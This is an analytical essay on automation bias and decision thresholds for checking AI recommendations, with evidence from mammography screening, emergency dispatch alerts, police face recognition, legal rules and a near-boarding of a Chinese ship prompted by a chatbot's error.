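Professionals can do as badly as the strained surgeon even without an emergency. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed breast X-rays on which a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system, had marked suspicious areas. The reviewers removed 193 of 394 false alarms, so d was about 0.49, and dismissed 13 of 316 true findings, so f was about 0.04. The AI had apparently marked all 13 of the dismissed findings. Since it did about half of the first readings, f was probably nearer 0.08 for its marks alone.

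The reviewers also caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those over tiny ones and only 21% of those over benign masses. An average d would therefore overstate how well they protected a woman with a benign mass.

The value of d can fall further when people have come to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, and inexperienced ones did so only 19.8% of the time. The usual figure for both groups was about 80%. That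 error rate in the suggestions is high for a real product, so the experiment shows that judgment can fall this far but doesn't establish how far it usually falls.

### What a remedy has to change

A hospital can try to raise d, lower f, lower c, or give the surgeon a better starting estimate of p. The model shows how much each change is worth. When her confidence is exactly at the no-check threshold, a check is worth

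(d − f) × BH/(B + H) − c

For the frail patient, BH/(B + H) is about 18.2, so a strained check is worth 0.35 × 18.2 − 1, or about 5.4. If the burden of the check were more than 6.4, it wouldn't be worthwhile at any level of confidence.

The formula also shows why making reviewers more suspicious is not enough. A surgeon who rejects ten percentage points more of the wrong recommendations, but also ten points more of the right ones, gains nothing at the threshold. The extra suspicion helps below the threshold, because wrong recommendations are more common there, but hurts above it.

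### Judging before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt the habit of accepting a recommendation, for example by making people answer before they see the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with simple explanations of the AI's advice in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The effect isn't dependable, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

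Experts who judge first may simply become harder to persuade. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, and others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. In the model's terms, both d and f went up. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it was a disadvantage. Deciding first took no extra time, but radiologists who did so were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

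Confidence in the first answer seems to be part of the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers accounted for which answer was right. The surgeon could guard against this by recording a probability, such as "about 60% for a perforation", instead of a diagnosis. A probability is easier to revise, though none of these experiments tested that.

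A 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no overall advantage in having doctors judge a case before seeing an AI's analysis. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. They also took about a minute less per case, or a minute and a half less once the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

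That trial also exposed a flaw in the procedure. When physicians entered their own diagnoses first, all three reappeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A surgeon who types "suspected perforation" before asking the system for a diagnosis may get her own guess back. If she judges first, she should keep her judgment out of the system until it has answered.

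These results suggest that a first judgment makes most sense where the system is prone to errors that a surgeon can spot, and least sense where the system is much better than she is. In some situations, a compromise is possible in which the system only flags that a decision deserves attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this on about 300 chess players. Telling players the best move helped them most at that moment, but they played worse in the moves that followed. Telling them only that the position was critical helped less at first, though it gave expert players over 70% of the benefit, and players did better in later moves. Players need time to think about such an alert, so the researchers recommend explicit instructions when speed matters most, provided that the system is reliable.

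### A second reviewer

How much a second surgeon helps depends on who she is and what she sees. Suppose two strained surgeons check the recommendation independently and cancel the operation if either objects. Together they catch 75% of wrong recommendations, but they also reject about 28% of right ones, and the cost of checking doubles to 2. At a confidence of 0.90, the value of checking rises from 4.3 to 6.0. At 0.95, it falls from 10.2 to 9.2, because the extra objections mostly stop operations that the patient needs. One rested colleague working alone would do better than both, with a value of 14.1 at 0.90.

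This calculation assumes that the two surgeons' mistakes are unrelated. If both read the same mislabelled results, or if the second mostly defers to the first, the hospital pays for two checks but gets little more than one.

In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs followed about as many of the aid's wrong directives as people working alone did. The 144 students used the same kind of flight simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs, and the aid again gave six wrong directives. The co-pilots also did multiplication problems to imitate a normal workload, which may have distracted them, but a second surgeon on a night shift has other work too.

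The same experiment tested two simpler measures, which also failed. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify every one. A short briefing on the error itself did help. Students who learned that people tend to follow such aids too readily, and how to avoid doing so, still obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That raises d from 0.36 to 0.57. However, the briefing didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed.

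Telling the second reviewer where an opinion came from may be easier still. In the breast-screening study, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or the AI had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They were warier of the AI than of their colleagues, mostly when caution was warranted. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist.

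### Time, checklists and practice

Protected time, when nobody interrupts or hurries the surgeon, is meant to make a strained check more like a rested one. At a confidence of 0.90, that change is worth 14.1 − 4.3, or 9.8, so the time is worth taking if the delay does less harm than that. At 0.97, where the strained surgeon would otherwise operate at once, the gain is only 3.4. Any harm from the delay falls on this patient and anyone else who is waiting. In the experiments on deadlines, many people stopped early, which suggests that people also need encouragement to use the time they have.

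Making the check easier also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of AI advice reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A screen that takes the surgeon straight to the part of the scan behind the recommendation may therefore help more than a paragraph of reasoning, but she may then look only at that part.

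Crisis checklists address a different weakness, which is that people under pressure forget steps they know. Gawande (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, reports a randomised trial with 17 operating-room teams in a simulator. Each team handled half of its emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding, with checklists and the other half from memory. Physicians scored recordings for whether the teams carried out 47 key steps. Teams missed 6% of the steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them.

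The trial didn't involve AI, so it doesn't show that a checklist would help anyone catch an AI's mistakes. But the gain could be large if it carried over. Suppose an error is visible at only one step of a check, such as comparing the name on the scan with the patient's wristband. Reducing the chance of skipping that step from 23% to 6% would raise the upper limit on d for that error from 0.77 to 0.94.

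Other simulations summarised in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* also found that checklists helped. In an intensive care unit, they raised the number of key items completed from seven to nine. On a surgical ward, a similar aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. However, a randomised trial in Swedish primary care, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, ran 100 simulations with 347 staff and found almost no benefit, except that teams with a checklist gave glucose sooner to a patient in a coma from low blood sugar. Many of the teams' problems couldn't be solved by a checklist. For example, in 76% of the cases that called for an adrenaline auto-injector, they didn't use it properly. A checklist reminds people of what they can already do, so it would help a surgeon who forgets to examine the abdomen but not one who can't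 interpret what she feels there.

Checklists also take work to introduce and use. Some of Gawande's participants put the lists down during a crisis, and participants also asked who should read them and when in an emergency to use them. The three hospital organisations that later adopted the lists tailored them to their own procedures and trained 362 clinicians.

Stress training goes further and has people rehearse under realistic pressure. It could raise d directly, by making the check routine, or indirectly, by making the emergency less alarming. The evidence is thin, since none of these trials trained people under stress and then measured whether they caught an AI system's errors. Some simulator results are encouraging. Some of Gawande's participants got better at using the checklists over a single day, and the Swedish teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in their first scenario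 and 96 in their second, though the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the exercise. Realistic simulators are expensive, most hospitals don't have one, and training in them takes staff away from patients. Training for AI errors would also need to include cases where the system is right, or surgeons might learn to reject everything it recommends.

### Holding reviewers to account

A hospital can hold a surgeon accountable for the outcome of an operation or for how she reached her decision. Blaming her for outcomes pushes her toward whichever error her managers punish less. Judging her on whether she looked at the evidence and can explain her choice could, in principle, raise d without raising f.

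The experiments give this idea mixed support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people followed automated aids less blindly when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only the students who weren't accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid.

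When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, however, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), which draws on studies of students as well as commercial pilots, describes the same pattern. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may tend to feel responsible. If the second explanation is right, a hospital can't produce the benefit with a new policy.

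The timing of the reminder may matter more than the amount of blame. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reported a trial with 96 physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
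| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that legal liability alone will make doctors careful. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. They may have improved physicians' choices about when to change their minds, rather than just making them defer more to good advice. Both the reminder group and the equal-responsibility group revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, but the equal-responsibility group was less accurate than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. The study had 24 people in each group and no real patients, so the result needs repeating.

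Reminders of this kind can't help when the physician and the system make the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that people may stop noticing them over time. Accountability for the process also adds work, because someone has to write down the reasons and someone else has to read them.

### Fixing the thresholds beforehand

A hospital can also work out the boundaries before any emergency, then compare the system's corrected confidence with them in a step outside the model. This doesn't change d or f, but it spares a strained surgeon from having to weigh B against H during the emergency.

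The hospital has to decide which reviewer it is planning for. If it uses the rested surgeon's range and she turns out to be strained, checking at a confidence of 0.70 loses 19.1 on average, when she should have dropped the matter. If it uses the strained surgeon's range and she is rested, the patient forgoes a gain of 6.3. When the hospital can't tell rested surgeons from strained ones and expects equal numbers of each, it should use the average values, d = 0.7 and f = 0.10. For the frail patient, the surgeon should then check at confidences between 0.78 and 0.98. This approach loses some precision, and the hospital also has to estimate d and f. One way is to put known errors into practice cases and count how many the staff catch and how many sound recommendations they reject.

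A serious objection to thresholds is that rules written in advance fail in cases nobody foresaw. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* makes a related point, that automated advice becomes brittle when its designers leave out a condition that matters. If the patient has a rare condition absent from the hospital's records, the stated 97% means very little, and B and H may be wrong too.

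How much this objection matters depends on how often unforeseen cases occur and how bad the results are. Suppose a fixed threshold gains 1 unit per patient in ordinary cases, compared with letting the surgeon improvise, and 2% of cases are unforeseen. The fixed threshold is still better overall unless it loses more than 49 units per unforeseen case. A needless operation on the frail patient loses 200 units, so a loss that large is quite possible. The objection is therefore a good reason not to make the threshold absolute.

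Still, a hospital can plan for emergencies it cannot foresee. Gawande's crisis checklists include one for dangerously low blood pressure and one for low oxygen, both for use when nobody knows the diagnosis. A threshold rule could include a similar provision. If the patient is unlike those in the records, important data are missing, or the examination contradicts the system, the surgeon should stop relying on the stated confidence, look for independent evidence and call a senior colleague. She could then depart from the threshold if she recorded why.

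Surgeons would sometimes misuse this exception to do what they already wanted to do, and sometimes fail to use it when they should, so the hospital would have to review the recorded exceptions and revise the rule. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends regular reviews of such policies and warns that accidents can happen even under good ones, especially when people are under stress. The worst cases are those that look ordinary, because nothing prompts the surgeon to invoke the exception. Complete discretion wouldn't help her there, since she would have no reason to suspect that anything was unusual.

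## Thresholds in use in medicine and police face recognition

Hospitals, ambulance services and police forces already compare AI scores with cut-offs set in advance. The harm that errors would cause should determine those cut-offs, but in practice the workload they create for staff can matter just as much.

### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score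 from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

A score of 10 places a mammogram in roughly the riskiest tenth but does not give the probability of cancer. According to *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, the developers calibrated the scale to divide mammograms into ten groups of equal size. The calibration carried over well to an Australian programme. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that 10.6% of women there scored 10. In MASAI's AI-supported group, about 8 women in 1,000 turned out to have breast cancer, including those whose cancer appeared after the screening. Even if all eight had been among the 100 women who scored 10, a woman with that score would have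 had only an 8% chance of cancer.

The trial's researchers chose the cut-off, and it largely determined the workload. Out of 1,000 mammograms, about 100 need two readings and 900 need one. That is 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a saving of 45%. The measured saving was 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Sending mammograms that scored 9 to two readers as well would have reduced the saving to about 40%.

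The table combines figures from the panel, HealthDay and epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
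|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support does not lead to appreciably more interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI support leads to fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes the 12% drop to the AI, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

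AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or perhaps never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks finding them was beneficial because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly, and results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

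The program's marks on the images probably explain the extra cancers found better than the cut-off does, since the cut-off only removed second readings. A hospital that copied the cut-off but left out the marks might save as much work but find fewer cancers.

The radiologists' own threshold for recalling a woman is low. In MASAI's interim analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, they recalled 2.2% of women in the AI-supported group and found cancer in 0.61% of the group, so slightly more than a quarter of the recalled women had cancer. A low threshold makes sense here because a recall leads to more tests, not straight to treatment.

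### Clearing a scan with no radiologist

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that most mammograms show no sign of cancer. A program that cleared the lowest-risk ones without a radiologist would save far more work than MASAI did. But the recommendation being accepted would then be "normal", and if it were wrong, a cancer would be missed without any radiologist having had a chance to see it.

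Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as 5,000 unnecessary readings, and a radiologist would spot three-quarters of the cancers. Clearing a normal scan saves one reading, so B = 1. If the woman has cancer, clearing her scan causes an average loss of 0.75 × 5,000, so H = 3,750. The threshold H/(H + B) is then about 99.97%, so the program should clear a scan only if the risk of cancer is below about 1 in 3,750. The average risk among the women in MASAI's AI-supported group was about thirty times that.

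To show that a program meets this standard by the 5% convention, a hospital would have to follow about 11,000 cleared women for two years without finding any cancers. MASAI could use a much looser cut-off because one radiologist still read every low-scoring mammogram. Dropping the second reading misses only the cancers that the second reader would have caught after the first missed them.

### Alerts during emergency calls

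A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions immediately, but the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest before telling the caller what to do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the chance of an arrest every second. If the estimate passed a preset threshold, the system was randomly assigned either to show the dispatcher an alert or to record it silently. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

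The alerts made little or no difference. Among 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the alerts' effect on the recognition rate could plausibly lie anywhere from two points worse to seven points better.

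Yet across the 169,049 calls it processed, the system detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the calls with a visible alert, it was also about 20 seconds faster. Dispatchers never recognised the arrest in 22 of the 318 calls about real arrests where an alert appeared.

One likely reason is that most alerts were false. Only 17.8% of the calls the system flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls dispatchers identified. The system also gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. A dispatcher who has seen four or five unexplained false alerts for every true one may well stop paying attention. The emergency staff in Mastrianni and colleagues' simulations also seldom changed their minds when advice arrived late.

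Ignoring the alerts would be sensible if false ones did enough harm. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls that were not arrests, raising the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. That is about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised, so heeding every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as one needless response. This seems very likely when ambulances are available, but less so when another patient is waiting for one.

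For a dispatcher who doubts an alert, 17.8% is too high a confidence because it includes obvious arrests, which the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. On the calls where heeding the alert would have changed the response, only 54 in 1,573, or 3.4%, were arrests. A reviewer who disagrees with a system's recommendation should have less confidence in it than in the system's recommendations overall, though here even 3.4% may be enough to act on.

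### What a face-matching score means

A police face-matching system compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and scores how alike each pair is. British police run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million photographs taken at police stations, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer can review either a fixed number of the closest faces or, as Grother explains in a set of slides, only those that score above a threshold. Without a threshold, the system always returns somebody, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

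The chance that a match is right depends on the threshold, how many other people are in the database and how likely the wanted person is to be in it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the effect of the threshold in the software that British police use, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

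Suppose police search for 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in such a database. At a threshold of 0.80, the system returns the right person in 99.0% of the searches for those 50, or about 49.5 correct matches. It also returns a wrong person in 2.7% of the other 950 searches, or about 25.7 false matches. The chance that a match is right is therefore 49.5/75.2, or about 66%. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds, counting one match per search.

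| Threshold | Right person returned, if in database | Someone returned, if not in database | Chance a match is right, if half are in database | Chance a match is right, if one in twenty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 14% |

A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory found no false matches, but the system missed about 8% of the people who were in the database. The test photographs came from only 401 people, so the absence of false matches is weaker evidence than a test on 3,914 different strangers would provide.

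A larger database gives the system more chances to find a lookalike. Computer Weekly reported that in tests of a different program, NEC's NeoFace, a threshold of 0.6 led to one false match in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The British database is about a hundred times the size of the one in the Cognitec tests. If every stranger's photograph had the same independent chance of passing 0.80, a false-match rate of 2.7% would rise to about 94%. Real faces aren't independent and the databases contain different people, so this estimate is crude, but it shows why the laboratory's figures are probably too favourable for a national search.

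The reliability of a match also depends on the makeup of the database and on who is in the photograph. At a threshold of 0.80, the system returned a wrong match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.1% for white women. If one in twenty of the women searched for is in the database, a match is right about 35% of the time for Black women and 98% of the time for white women. An officer who trusts both matches equally will badly misjudge at least one of them. A wrong match can make a suspect of someone in the database, usually someone from the same group as the person in the photograph.

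Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would reduce the false-match rate in searches for Black women to 1.2%, and raise the chance that a match is right from 35% to about 81%. It would lose only 1.4% of the correct matches for Black women in the database. Most of the photographs behind these figures were clear, and the loss could be much larger with blurred ones.

Thresholds for different programs can't be compared directly because each program has its own scale, as NIST, the US standards institute, warns. A threshold of 0.6 on NeoFace is not necessarily laxer than 0.8 on Cognitec's software, and the program due to replace Cognitec's uses scores in the thousands. NeoFace's default is 0.6, and London's Metropolitan Police use the same setting for live cameras, according to ID Tech Wire. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of NeoFace found no statistically significant differences between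 groups at 0.6, but a significant imbalance at 0.58 and below. There was one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64.

With live cameras, it is especially easy to confuse the error rate per face scanned with the error rate per alert. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Officers respond only to alerts, so they need to know what share of alerts are correct, which the error rate per face doesn't measure.

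### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

British police tried a stricter threshold and soon abandoned it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the country. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

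The Home Office's summary, published days earlier, acknowledges the bias but does not mention the reversal. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would leave another 10,500 searches without leads. The published figures don't show how many of the lost leads were right. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and few of the correct ones, which suggests that police lost little of value. But a blurred street-camera image may score low even against the right person, so a stricter threshold could also have discarded many good leads. Police could find out by sampling the matches that the higher threshold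 removed and checking how those investigations ended. Counting leads alone measures neither B nor H, because a false lead counts as much as a true one.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. According to the summary, the system has an over 99% chance of returning the right person when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the rate was about 99% at a threshold of 0.80 but only 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office's figure comes from those tests, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

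A low threshold can still be reasonable for deciding whom to investigate. If a false lead takes an hour of a detective's time and a true one solves a rape, police should follow up even leads that are probably wrong. However, false leads also burden innocent people, and this system does not spread that burden equally. The low threshold becomes dangerous if an officer treats a lead as sufficient grounds for an arrest, because a mistaken arrest does far more harm than a mistaken inquiry.

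### From a match to an arrest

British policy treats a face recognition match as intelligence, not evidence, according to the Home Office. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces, and investigators must always look for other evidence before they make an arrest or otherwise act on the match.

Some investigators don't follow this policy. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays The Guardian's account of an official inspection from November 2026. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that matches were only intelligence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

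Comparing the faces again is a weaker check than it seems, because the officer is looking at the same two pictures the system compared. The system selected the face from a huge database because it resembles the photograph, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes. A second officer who repeats the comparison may well make the same mistake.

Other evidence can raise the probability of a correct match much more. Suppose that wrongly arresting someone is nine times as bad as rightly arresting someone is good, so the threshold for an arrest is 0.90. (Arrest law sets no such number.) To reach that threshold, the earlier match with a 66% chance of being right needs further evidence that is about five times as likely if the suspect is the right person as if they are not. The match with a 35% chance needs evidence about 17 times as likely.

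A phone record that places the suspect near the scene could easily be strong enough, since most lookalikes in a national database would have been somewhere else. An earlier arrest adds almost nothing, though an officer might find it persuasive, because police have detained everyone in the database before, including any false match.

It is unclear how often these mistakes lead to arrests. According to Wilding and Boffey, by November 2025 British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says police do not log these searches, so some mistakes could go unnoticed. Live cameras have caused at least one wrongful stop. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, says London police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

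Three misidentifications in Detroit led to lawsuits and a stricter policy on face recognition. The city's police used the technology only nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Fewer searches create far fewer opportunities for a wrongful arrest, but may also leave some crimes unsolved. As with the British reversal, the number of searches alone isn't enough to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

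### What the law asks of reviewers

Britain has no comprehensive law on police face recognition. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised one in November 2026, along with a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement sets no matching threshold, but it says a new search algorithm will be available to forces from 2027. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in laboratory tests, the replacement found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches across a range of thresholds. Those results are much better than Cognitec's, but blurred photographs and a database of 19 million would be a harder test.

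The European Union's AI Act, which does not bind British police, goes further. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. For face recognition at a distance, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police if it would be disproportionate. The Act sets no minimum for how confident the two people must be or how many false matches they must be able to catch. When police run the search after the event, another article prohibits them from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone. These duties apply to police face recognition from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical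 devices from August 2028.

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance revised in January 2026, software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for that review. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify either.

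A system that read an ultrasound and recommended emergency surgery would therefore count as a device on both grounds, and its developer would have to convince the regulator that it was safe and effective. But neither the American guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum confidence level for acting on a recommendation, so the surgeon and her hospital would still have to choose one.

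## Military targeting and intelligence

A military officer usually has to judge a distant target from photographs, intercepted messages and databases while an enemy tries to mislead him. A mistake can kill hundreds of people or start a war. In two cases from the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026, false information travelled a long way through the American military. Officials caught it at the last moment in one case and missed it in the other.

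### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relied on four unnamed people who knew about it.

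Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a report in the military's standard format. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the mistake, and commanders treated the report as accurate.

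The operation went a long way. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the relevant part of CNN's text. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two, and one other source, said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the planned boarding, officials looked into the report more deeply, found that the analyst had used AI to produce it, and realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's wording credits officials who were examining the analyst's report.)

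CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the published facts would also fit a misreading of an ambiguous cargo entry. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's judgment of what China would have done. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

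### Where a threshold would have helped

A confidence threshold for boarding the ship would probably not have stopped the operation, because the commanders would have rated their confidence high. They had a report in a familiar format and, as far as anyone has said, no sign that its central claim came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes this worse because it makes officers more confident while showing them less about where the data came from.

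A confidence threshold would have been more likely to help one step earlier, when the analyst decided whether to circulate the finding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a hundred similarly suspicious ships carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot recognises 90% of those cargoes but also wrongly reports nuclear components on 1% of the other ships. Among 10,000 suspicious ships, it would flag 90 correctly and 99 wrongly, so a flag would be right about 48% of the time. If only one suspicious ship in a thousand carried such a cargo, a flag would be right about 8% of the time. An analyst who made a rough estimate like this would have seen that the claim needed more evidence.

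Boarding the ship would also have been a check, since a search would have revealed the cargo. But its cost c included the risk of a fight with China, whereas rereading the manifest would have taken an analyst perhaps an hour. The officers should have reread the manifest first at almost any level of confidence, unless the ship was about to get out of reach. Feng quotes a Chinese AI expert who recommends the old intelligence practice of comparing several sources. Those sources have to be independent, because another chatbot reading the same manifest could repeat the error.

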